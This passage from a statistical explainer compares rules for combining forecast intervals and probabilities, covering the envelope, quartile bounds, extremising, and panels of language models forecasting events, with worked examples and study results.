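Most of these comparisons measure only coverage, which doesn't penalise wide intervals. Park and Budescu therefore also applied a score similar to the interval score to two of the 20 factual questions. The envelope's score worsened rapidly as groups grew. Quartile and median bounds did best, followed by mean bounds and then probability averaging. When they checked all 20 questions, only the scores for mean and quartile bounds improved consistently with group size, except on a few very difficult questions.

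Two questions are too few to rank the rules, but they show how misleading coverage can be. On the factual questions, the median had far too little coverage but was among the best by this score. Its intervals were narrow and little affected by people who gave enormous ranges. The upper bounds were strongly skewed, so a few huge numbers could greatly raise the mean.

### Intervals from statistical models

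Statistical models are overconfident for a different reason. Ellis (2016), in *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts*, explains that the standard formulas assume the chosen model is correct, so they leave out the chance that another model would have been better.

With two models, the envelope can offset this error quite well. The M3 competition, the predecessor of M4, had 3,003 series. The next table shows the coverage of intervals from exponential smoothing, from ARIMA and from the envelope of the two. The last two columns are for intervals simulated from the models' past errors.

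| Forecast | 80% intervals | 95% intervals | 80%, simulated | 95%, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 75% | 90% | 72% | 88% |
| ARIMA | 74% | 88% | 70% | 86% |
| Envelope | 83% | 94% | 80% | 92% |

If the two models' misses had been independent and equally common on both sides, the envelope of the 80 per cent intervals would have covered about 97 per cent of outcomes. It actually covered 83 per cent, which implies an error correlation of roughly 0.85 under the normal assumptions used earlier. The envelope was well calibrated because there were only two models, both moderately overconfident, and their errors were highly correlated. A third or fourth model could have made it too wide.

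The result also varied with the type of data. Ellis tested the envelope on the M1 and M3 series and on 1,311 tourism series. He judged it too wide for monthly data at the 80 per cent level. For non-seasonal series, it was still too narrow at both the 80 and 95 per cent levels in all three collections, but it worked well for seasonal series at the 95 per cent level. An average over all the M3 series can therefore hide intervals that are too wide for one kind of data and too narrow for another.

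Ellis also quotes a critic's objection that "you only need one bad model, and the prediction intervals are screwed". He shows an example with five methods in which the envelope was plainly too wide. Quartile bounds are safer against a bad model because, in a large group, one interval that is far too wide moves each quartile by only about one place in the ordered list. The quartiles stay within the range of the sound forecasts as long as fewer than a quarter of the members produce such intervals.

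*Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality in the United States* (Taylor and Taylor, 2023) cites a much larger test, in which Grushka-Cockayne and Jose combined several methods' 95 per cent intervals for all 100,000 M4 series. Median bounds and interior trimming gave the best results overall. Interior trimming widens the interval, so its success suggests that many of the individual intervals were too narrow. The widened interval is still narrower than the envelope because interior trimming averages the forecasts that remain. Petropoulos and Svetunkov also used the median for the bounds of their four models, and their M4 entry ranked sixth for intervals as well.

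A forecaster with many series can also learn weights for combining the bounds. In *Forecast with Forecasts*, Kang, Cao and colleagues (2020) trained a model to choose the weights for each series from the distances between every pair of methods' forecasts (45 distances for ten methods). For intervals, they also measured the distances between the bounds. They report better point forecasts and intervals than the methods they compared theirs with, without having to choose features of the historical data.

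Taking the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound did poorly on COVID-19 deaths, where dozens of teams supplied intervals. Over the 30 test weeks in the 2023 study, its interval score for 95 per cent intervals averaged about 3.4 times that of mean bounds. Interior trimming, with the share to drop chosen from past scores, did about as well as mean bounds, and exterior trimming was 27 per cent worse.

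In the longer study of the same hub, Taylor and Taylor again found the envelope to be the worst rule for both new and cumulative deaths. For new deaths, its score for 95 per cent intervals was 3.2 times that of mean bounds. For cumulative deaths, it was only 46 per cent worse, but outliers had made mean bounds very inaccurate too. Interior trimming was 46 per cent better than the mean, which Taylor and Taylor take as a sign that many teams' intervals were too narrow. Wider intervals would therefore have been better, but the envelope made them far too wide.

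### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

Mean bounds average the members' quantiles. Averaging their probabilities gives a different answer, and the difference comes from how each rule treats disagreement.

Suppose one forecaster expects inflation of 2 per cent and another expects 4 per cent, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1 point. Their 90 per cent intervals are 0.36 to 3.64 and 2.36 to 5.64. Averaging the bounds gives 1.36 to 4.64, which is as wide as each forecaster's interval. Another method is to average the probabilities that the two forecasters give of inflation staying below each level. The combined lower bound is the level at which this average reaches 5 per cent, and the upper bound is where it reaches 95 per cent. This gives 0.72 to 5.28, about 39 per cent wider than the interval from averaging the bounds.

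If the second forecaster expected 8 per cent instead of 4, averaging the bounds would give an interval of 3.36 to 6.64. Its width would not change, although the two forecasters now disagree sharply. Each would give this supposed 90 per cent interval less than a 9 per cent chance of containing the outcome. Averaging the probabilities would give an interval of 0.72 to 9.28.

*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) shows that, in general, the variance of the probability average equals the members' average variance plus the variance of their means. The variance of the quantile average is never higher than the members' average variance, and it doesn't depend on how far apart their means are. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) shows that both averages have the same mean and that the quantile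 average always has the lower variance. This difference in variance is why averaging probabilities gave more cautious forecasts of bank losses than averaging the VaRs.

A wider distribution can be better or worse calibrated, depending on the members. Suppose they are unbiased, all state the same variance V, and are calibrated, so that V is also their actual error variance. Let D be the average squared distance of their best guesses from the group's mean. By the ambiguity decomposition, the error variance of the mean forecast is V − D. For normal forecasts, the three variances are:

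| | Variance |
|---|---|
| Actual errors of the mean forecast | V − D |
| Quantile average | V |
| Probability average | V + D |

Both averages are too wide when the members are calibrated, and the probability average is too wide by twice as much. Averaging makes the best guess more accurate, but neither rule narrows the distribution to match. If the members are overconfident, their stated variance is below V, and either average may be about right. The quantile average suits mildly overconfident members, and the probability average suits more severely overconfident ones.

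The evidence fits this pattern fairly well. Lichtendahl and colleagues compared the two averages on forecasts of growth and inflation from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The quantile average did better whether the probability average was overconfident or underconfident. When the probability average is overconfident, the quantile average has an even narrower distribution, but it can still do better because the distribution's shape also affects the score.

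Cooke found the opposite in 49 panels of experts on subjects such as ice sheets, volcanic eruptions and invasive carp. The 530 experts also answered 580 questions from their fields with known answers, so that Cooke could test their calibration. Only 26 per cent of the experts passed the calibration test at the 5 per cent level. The probability average failed it in only two panels, while the quantile average failed in 28, including 15 where it failed even at the 0.1 per cent level.

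This is strong evidence that averaging quantiles leaves severe overconfidence in place, but weaker evidence that the probability average was well calibrated. The panels had about 12 test questions each. Perfectly calibrated 90 per cent intervals would contain all 12 answers 28 per cent of the time, so such a short test can hardly detect intervals that are too wide. On Cooke's measure of informativeness, the quantile average had a mean score of 1.03 and the probability average 0.49. When he multiplied accuracy by informativeness, the two scored almost the same, at 0.14 and 0.15.

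Averaging probabilities also gave more accurate best guesses in these panels. The median of the probability average was typically off by 43 per cent of the true value, compared with 63 per cent for the average of the experts' medians. Experts' answers sometimes differed by orders of magnitude, and one very large median can dominate an average of medians.

Cooke recommends averaging quantiles for a different task, interpolation. Suppose experts have estimated how far a plume of pollution spreads sideways at 10 and 20 kilometres from its source, and we need an estimate for 15 kilometres. The two distributions describe different quantities, so the distance between them is not disagreement. Averaging the probabilities would count that distance as uncertainty, and could make the spread at 15 kilometres look more uncertain than the spread at 20.

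### Which rule to use

The right rule depends on how overconfident the members are, how strongly their errors correlate and, for the envelope, how many members there are. Suppose ten unbiased members give equally wide intervals with a stated coverage of 90 per cent. The table uses the normal model from the earlier examples to estimate roughly what their actual coverage would have to be for each combination to contain 90 per cent of outcomes. The combined interval is too wide if the members' coverage is higher than the figure shown, and too narrow if it is lower.

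| Error correlation | Mean bounds | Probability averaging | Quartile bounds | Envelope of ten | Envelope of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | about 40% | 60% | 20% | 73% |
| 0.8 | 86% | 81% | 78% | 60% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 88% | 86% | 84% | 73% | 85% |

The business students' stock-price forecasts had a coverage of 82 per cent. For them, quartile bounds would be too wide at correlations of 0.5 and 0.8 and slightly too narrow at 0.9. The envelope of ten would be too wide at all three correlations, and mean bounds would be slightly too narrow at 0.8 and above. Park and Budescu found that quartile bounds were too wide for these students, which fits the two lower correlations. The table is less reliable when people's intervals differ enormously in width, as they did on the factual questions.

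For members that are calibrated or only slightly overconfident, the evidence favours median bounds, or mean bounds if wild forecasts are rare. With four or more clearly overconfident members, quartile bounds and interior trimming are better choices, as is probability averaging if the members supply full distributions. Park and Budescu recommend the envelope only for small groups. The M3 results support using it for two overconfident models with highly correlated errors, if neither is likely to produce an absurdly wide interval. With ten members, the envelope would suit only a group whose 90 per cent intervals miss at least a quarter of outcomes when the correlation is 0.9, and the miss rate would have to be much higher at lower correlations.

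A forecaster who has a record of past intervals and outcomes can correct the width more directly. If the median bounds have contained 75 per cent of outcomes instead of 90, the forecaster can multiply the interval's width by the factor that would have brought past coverage to 90 per cent, which is 1.43 under the normal model. Unlike the envelope's extra width, this factor is based on the size of past errors and does not automatically increase when another model is added.

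## Yes-or-no events: combining probabilities from people and language models

The average of several probabilities for a yes-or-no event tends to be too close to 50 per cent, even if every member is calibrated, because members who give the same probability may have different evidence for it. The combined forecast can therefore be underconfident, whereas averaging the bounds of several intervals often gives an interval that is too narrow, and so overconfident.

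### An answer outside the range of the forecasts

Suppose two analysts forecast whether a company will win a contract. Both start at 50 per cent. One talks to a supplier, the other studies a rival's bid, and each arrives at 70 per cent. The mean, median, minimum and maximum of their forecasts are all 70 per cent, but someone with both pieces of evidence should be more confident than that.

The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 50 per cent corresponds to odds of 1, and 70 per cent to odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Each analyst's evidence therefore multiplied the odds by 2.33. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, the combined odds are 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44, a probability of about 84 per cent, which is higher than either forecast.

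If both analysts had read the same newspaper report instead, there would be only one piece of evidence and the right answer would be 70 per cent. The gap between the two answers grows quickly with the number of members. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) retells an example from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which ten advisers each tell President Obama that a raid on Osama bin Laden has a 70 per cent chance of success. Starting from 50 per cent, ten independent pieces of evidence would put the odds of success at about 4,800 to 1. If all ten advisers had relied on the same intelligence report, the odds would be 7 to 3.

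The pooled answer also depends on the starting point. If the two analysts had started at 90 per cent and independent bad news had brought each of them down to 70, each piece of news would have multiplied the odds by 0.26. The pooled answer would then be 38 per cent, lower than either forecast.

### Why averaging calibrated probabilities spoils their calibration

In *Combining probability forecasts*, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved that any weighted average of two or more distinct, calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated, unless one forecast has all the weight. For example, the two analysts might forecast many contracts, half of which the company wins. Each analyst's evidence points the right way 70 per cent of the time, so each always forecasts 70 or 30 per cent and is calibrated.

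| The two forecasts | Share of contracts | Mean forecast | How often the company wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 70% | 29% | 70% | 84% |
| One 70%, one 30% | 42% | 50% | 50% |
| Both 30% | 29% | 30% | 16% |

When the analysts' mean forecast is 70 per cent, the company wins 84 per cent of the time. The mean is still more accurate than one analyst's forecast, with a Brier score of 0.193 against 0.210. Correctly pooled forecasts would score 0.181, so averaging gives a little over half of the possible improvement.

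The ambiguity decomposition gives a short proof for equal weights. Let p be one member's probability, p̄ the members' mean and y the outcome, coded 0 or 1. If a member is calibrated, a share p of the events to which it gives probability p will happen, so over many events the average of p·y equals the average of p². Averaging this over the members, and splitting the average of p² into p̄² plus the members' spread, gives

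average of p̄·y = average of p̄² + average spread

If the mean were calibrated too, the average of p̄·y would equal the average of p̄² and the spread would be zero. So the mean can be calibrated only if the members never disagree. The same equation implies that when the mean rises by one percentage point, the frequency of the event rises on average by 1 + (average spread)/(variance of the mean) points. For the analysts this is 1.72 points, so a mean of 70% goes with a frequency of about 84%. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* also finds that an average becomes more underconfident as the members become more diverse.

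Random error can also push an average towards the middle. Baron, Mellers and colleagues explain in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) that the probability scale is compressed at its ends, so an error near 0 or 1 can move a forecast further towards the middle than towards the end. For example, an event might have a true chance of 95 per cent, or odds of 19 to 1. One forecaster gets the odds right, one overstates them fivefold and one understates them fivefold. Their probabilities are 95, 99 and 79 per cent, and the mean is 91. The median is 95, and so is the log-odds mean, which averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back into a probability.

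### Extremising and the evidence from forecasting tournaments

Extremising corrects a timid average by pushing it away from 50 per cent. The usual method raises the odds to a power d:

extremised odds = (combined odds)^d

Setting d = 1 leaves a forecast unchanged, while d = 2 moves 70 per cent to 84. That is the right answer for two analysts who both start at 50 per cent and reach 70 per cent from independent evidence. More generally, if all n members start at 50 per cent and the rule is applied to the mean of their log-odds, the right value is d = n when their evidence is independent and d = 1 when they share all of it.

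Extremising pushes the combined forecast away from 50 per cent, which is different from taking the minimum or maximum. If three models give an event probabilities of 20, 25 and 30 per cent, the maximum is 30, while extremising with d = 1.73 lowers the combined forecast to about 13. Pushing away from 50 per cent is only a convenient approximation. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that the correct push is away from the prior probability, the one that members held before they saw their evidence. For the analysts who started at 90 per cent, ordinary extremising would have raised the forecast when it should have fallen.

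The best-known evidence comes from a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Research teams collected probabilities for geopolitical events from large groups of people. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, gave more weight to its better forecasters and extremised the result. According to the 2023 retelling of Tetlock's work, extremising changed a group average of 30 per cent to 15 or even 10 per cent, which corresponds to a d between 2.0 and 2.6.

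*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that extremising generally improved the project's averages, but that the averages of teams of superforecasters, the people with the best records, often needed little or none. Forecasts within these teams had largely converged, probably on what someone with all the team's information would have said. Averages also needed less extremising when the forecasters considered themselves more expert.

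Some of the measured benefit of extremising may also have come from the tournament's scoring rule. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) argues that the rule was improper, meaning that a forecaster could sometimes expect a better score by stating a probability other than the one they believed. Under an ordinary Brier score, someone who says 75 per cent when the true chance is 60 per cent expects a score of 0.2625, which is worse than the 0.24 expected from an honest forecast. An improper rule can reward that exaggeration. The project would probably have won under a proper rule too, since its superforecasters were 35 to 72 per cent more accurate than any other research team.

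### When extremising backfires

If the two analysts read the same report, raising their 70 per cent to 84 increases the expected Brier score from 0.210 to 0.231. If their evidence was independent, the same change reduces the expected score by the same amount, 0.021. For a user who thinks the two cases equally likely, the best forecast is 77 per cent. Whether extremising helps therefore depends on how much evidence the members share, which a user can't tell from the forecasts alone.

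Extremising makes the combined forecast worse when the members are overconfident. Suppose every member gives 90 per cent for events that happen 70 per cent of the time. Their mean has an expected Brier score of 0.25, no better than always forecasting 50 per cent. Squaring the odds moves the forecast from 90 to 98.8 per cent and worsens the score to 0.293. The forecast should instead move towards 50 per cent. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when to make this adjustment, which it calls anti-extremising.

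In the model of *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), where forecasters hold different information, extremising slightly is more likely to improve one common type of average than to harm it. This is a theoretical argument for extremising slightly by default, but it doesn't support larger adjustments. The value of d also has to be estimated, and one that suited one tournament's forecasters may not suit the next panel.

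### Language models and leaked outcomes

Language models can give a probability for almost any question, so a large panel is easy to assemble. In an early test, Schoenegger and colleagues took the median of 12 models' forecasts on 31 questions from a live forecasting tournament. According to *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), they found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between this median and a crowd of 925 people. The test showed that the approach was viable, but 31 questions may be too few to detect a sizeable difference. If the gap between the two crowds' squared errors had a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, an average gap of 0.05 could still be due to chance.

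Live questions take months to resolve, so researchers often test models on past events, whose outcomes may be in the models' training data. Douven asked 15 models for probabilities on questions from Manifold, a prediction market where traders bet on events and the price serves as a probability. All 11 models he could compare were more accurate on questions resolved before their training data ended, by 5 to 26 percentage points. On his main set of 208 questions, the mean of five small models had a Brier score 36 per cent higher than that of ten larger, commercially hosted ones. On 94 questions resolved after all the models' training had ended, the gap was 9 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked ninth instead of second.

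Web search is another source of leaks. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, repeated searches after events had happened and told the search services to return only pages from before the forecast date. With one service, the results still virtually stated the outcome for 92 per cent of the questions. A model that read those results had a Brier score of 0.080, compared with 0.224 when it read results saved while the questions were open. Such leaks matter especially for weighted combinations, since the weights may favour whichever member's search results leaked the most answers.

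### Fifteen models without web search

On the 94 leak-free questions, the mean of Douven's 15 models had a Brier score of 0.313 and their median 0.343. A constant forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. The models could not search the web, and their mean ranked the events no better than chance. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, it gave the higher probability to the one that happened 49.8 per cent of the time. Forecasts unrelated to the outcome score 0.313 if they typically lie 25 points from 50 per cent, so the mean was far too confident given the information the models had.

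This probably explains why the mean beat the median. Averaging overconfident members helps because, when they disagree, it moves the combined forecast towards the middle. The log-odds mean, which gives more influence to very confident forecasts, did worse than the median. Extremising any of these combinations would have made it worse.

Douven trained a logistic regression, which fits a weight for each model's probability, on 160 earlier questions. It scored 0.241. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher probability from one of those nine models lowered the combined forecast. The weights were larger for models whose errors differed from the others', and almost unrelated to the models' own accuracy. He concludes that the regression benefits from diversity instead of merely picking the best models.

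The size of the benefit is less certain. The regression beat the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its lead came from large gains on a minority of them. It was also only 0.009 better than always forecasting 50 per cent, so most of its improvement over the mean could have come from being less confident. A formula that Douven extracted from a related neural network supports this explanation. It subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and converts the difference into a forecast that is always between 27 and 73 per cent. It scored 0.243, almost the same as the regression. Still, the regression ranked 63 per cent of pairs correctly, so it extracted some information that the mean had lost.

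### Four models with the same search results

Tao and colleagues gave four models search results for questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. The questions opened in September 2026, after the models' release, and 144 had resolved by the time of scoring. The table shows Brier scores for the last forecast before each question closed.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 |
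| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 |
| Mean of the four | 0.219 |
| Median of the four | 0.215 |
| Half market price, half mean of the four | 0.189 |
| 80% market price, 20% mean of the four | 0.179 |
| Market price | 0.176 |

The mean and median did about as well as the best model. They couldn't do much better because the models rarely disagreed by much. The models' average score is 0.225, so by the ambiguity decomposition their typical distance from the mean was only about 8 percentage points. All four read the same search results, which must have made their errors more alike than those of models that search for themselves. The median's small lead over the mean may come from Claude Sonnet 5, which was overconfident about events it considered unlikely. Events to which it gave a probability of about 5 per cent happened 38 per cent of the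 time.

Combining forecasts still protected against picking a weak model. The best three models were so close that their order could be chance, but a user who had picked Claude Sonnet 5 would have scored 0.244. When Tao and colleagues repeated the last forecasts with another search service's results, Claude Sonnet 5 nearly caught up, and the order of the four models bore no relation to their earlier order. Past rankings from one search service would therefore have been a poor guide to choosing a model beforehand.

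The four models' mean was as well calibrated as the market, so extremising it would have had little to correct. That calibration is consistent with Ranjan and Gneiting's result, which applies to calibrated members, because overconfidence in some members can offset the underconfidence that averaging introduces. The mean trailed the market because it was only about half as good at giving different probabilities to events that happened and events that didn't. Tao and colleagues attribute most of the largest gaps to public information that the models had not seen, which no combination rule can supply.

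### A strong member or a different one

In the weather section, one strong model beat most of the averages that included weaker ones. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, found something similar for 30 technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Twenty language models each ranked the projects by expected funds, using comparisons of every pair. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual order, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is what chance would give.

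Combining the three best models gave a rank correlation of about 0.69, lower than any of the three alone. (A mean is guaranteed to do at least as well as its average member on squared error, but not on rank correlation.) Combining all 20 models also did worse than the best model alone, as did pairing the best model with the best human investor, at 0.67. Only one pair did better than the best model, with a correlation of 0.77, and that difference could easily be chance.

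But Gemini 2.5 Pro was known to be the best member only in hindsight. Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 other projects, and the models' rankings in the two tests had a correlation of only 0.54. Someone who used the first test to choose a model would probably have got a good one, but not reliably the best. With so few projects, the results are better evidence against adding weak members than against combining several strong ones.

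Aitchison and colleagues asked which models a user limited to five forecasts should choose. They used 113 questions from a 2025 tournament and five models with similar accuracy, one of them trained specifically for forecasting. They tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one. The best combination consisted of two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

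They then measured how much the best possible score fell if one of these models was unavailable, on a scale where always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points and removing the specially trained model lowered it by about 0.6. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy, but it added the most because its forecasts were the least similar to the others'. The researchers chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it, and they report no margins of error, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

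Such differences may become harder to find as models improve. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites two studies that found that errors are more strongly correlated among more capable models. A panel of the strongest models could therefore gain less from averaging than a panel of slightly weaker ones.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested whether two weaker models can replace a stronger one. They sorted 70 forecasters, each a model with a particular prompt and set of information, into 16 overlapping groups, and learned weights for each pair on separate training data. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest forecaster. In all 16, at least one pair came within 5 per cent of the strongest forecaster's Brier score, and adding more members did not consistently help.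 This is encouraging for users who can't afford the best model. But with about 70 pairs per group, the best pair probably did well partly by luck, and a user would need to know beforehand which pair to choose.

### Repeated runs of one system

A language model gives different probabilities when asked the same question twice, and a system that searches the web may also find different articles each time. Averaging several runs removes some of this variation. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (*AIA Forecaster*, 2025) ran their system ten times on each question in a set from ForecastBench, a standard benchmark for forecasting by language models.

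| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten | 0.1140 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 0.1142 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 |
| Log-odds mean, extremised | 0.1085 |
| Mean, extremised | 0.1076 |

The mean, trimmed mean and median scored almost the same. This makes sense for runs that share the same strengths and weaknesses and rarely make large errors. The runs typically lay only about 6 points from their mean, as calculated from the ambiguity decomposition.

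Extremising helped more than averaging had. Alur and colleagues used d = √3 (about 1.73), which they took from earlier theoretical work instead of fitting it to their questions. They found that language models tend to give cautious probabilities, such as 60 per cent when 85 would be justified. Extremising probably helped mainly by correcting this caution, since ten runs of one system share much of their evidence. The median forecast of human superforecasters on the same benchmark scored best with a similar d of 1.72, although the Good Judgment Project's superforecaster teams had needed almost no extremising. Perhaps the benchmark's forecasters had shared less of their information. A d chosen after the outcomes are known will also look somewhat better than it should.

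So the same correction would have made Douven's combinations worse, had little to correct in *ForecastGym*, and clearly improved the AIA Forecaster. Because all three panels consisted of language models, a user can't infer the right d from the type of forecaster and has to check how often past events with a combined forecast of, say, 70 per cent happened.

Alur and colleagues also tried replacing the average with a language model that read all ten forecasts and their reasoning. When the model produced its own final probability, it scored 0.1168, worse than the mean, because it gave too much weight to unusual opinions. When it had to pick one of the ten forecasts, it did worse still, at 0.1191. It improved on the mean, scoring 0.1125, only when it could search for new evidence to settle the disagreements and changed the forecast only if it was highly confident.

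Including a market price in the combination can also help. On 1,610 harder questions from an active prediction market, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market 0.111, but a mixture with about two thirds of the weight on the market did better than either, scoring 0.106. In *ForecastGym*, no tested mixture beat the market. The market's lead was larger there, and its traders may already have used the information the models found.

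The rules differ most when a run fails. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that makes five runs per question and records 50 per cent for any run that fails. If one run fails and the other four give 95 per cent, the mean is 86, the log-odds mean is about 91 and the median is 95. But a faulty forecast near zero distorts the log-odds mean more than the mean. If four runs give 70 per cent and a faulty one gives 0.1 per cent, the mean is 56, the log-odds mean is 33 and the median is 70. If the faulty run gives exactly zero, the log-odds mean is zero whatever the other runs give.

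### The minimum and maximum as forecasts

The minimum or maximum of several probabilities is biased, as any extreme is, and it also depends on whether the question is "Will the bill pass?" or "Will the bill fail?". The three models that gave an event 20, 25 and 30 per cent also gave 80, 75 and 70 per cent to it not happening. The maximums are 30 and 80, which add up to 110 per cent. The mean and median don't have this problem.

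The maximum also fails to capture independent evidence. In the contract example, it gives 70 per cent both when the analysts agree on 70, where the right answer is 84, and when they disagree, where the right answer is 50. Over all the contracts, its Brier score is 0.210, the same as one analyst's, so including the second analyst does not improve the score.

Douven tested the harmonic mean, which leans strongly towards the lowest forecast, but not the minimum. The harmonic mean of 10 and 90 per cent is 18 per cent. For the ten larger models on the leak-free questions, the harmonic mean scored 0.378, against 0.312 for the ordinary mean and 0.343 for the median. Its lean towards "no" worsened the score even though slightly more than half of those events did not happen.

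### The minimum and maximum as alarms

A user who only needs a warning can sound an alarm whenever the combined probability passes a threshold, such as 10 per cent. The maximum passes it when any model's probability does, the minimum only when every model's does, and the median of three models when at least two do.

Suppose three models monitor 10,000 machines, of which 100 are about to fail. Each model misses 20 per cent of the failures and gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of the sound machines, and the models' mistakes are independent. The maximum misses a failure only if all three models miss it, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. It gives a false alarm for a sound machine if any of the models does, so its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 per cent.

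| Alarm based on | Failures missed, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 20 | 990 | 7% |
| Maximum (any model) | 0.8 | 2,683 | 4% |
| Median (two of three) | 10.4 | 277 | 24% |
| Minimum (all three) | 48.8 | 10 | 84% |

The median is better than one model on both counts. The maximum catches nearly every failure, but 96% of its alarms are false, and people may stop responding to them. Most of the minimum's alarms are correct, but it misses almost half the failures. With these figures, the maximum is better than the median only if a missed failure is more than about 250 times as bad as a false alarm, and the minimum is better than the median only if a missed failure is less than about 7 times as bad.

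Shared mistakes weaken all three effects. If the models share a single verdict on half the machines and judge the rest independently, the maximum misses about 10 failures instead of fewer than one, and still gives 1,836 false alarms. Anyone relying on the maximum to catch nearly every failure should check how often all three models missed the same failure in past data.

Lowering the alarm threshold is usually a better way to catch more failures than taking the maximum. If a missed failure costs C times as much as a false alarm, a user with a calibrated combined probability should raise the alarm whenever it exceeds 1/(1 + C), which is 5 per cent for C = 19. Unlike the maximum, this rule doesn't become more sensitive as the panel grows. If ten models each gave false alarms for 10 per cent of healthy machines, and their mistakes were independent, the maximum would give false alarms for 65 per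 cent of those machines.

The maximum makes more sense when the models forecast different events. If one model forecasts overheating and another a broken bearing, a low probability from the first is no reason to doubt the second, and averaging them could understate the risk of a broken bearing. But the maximum still understates the chance that at least one of the events happens. If they are independent and each has a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent, nearly twice the maximum.
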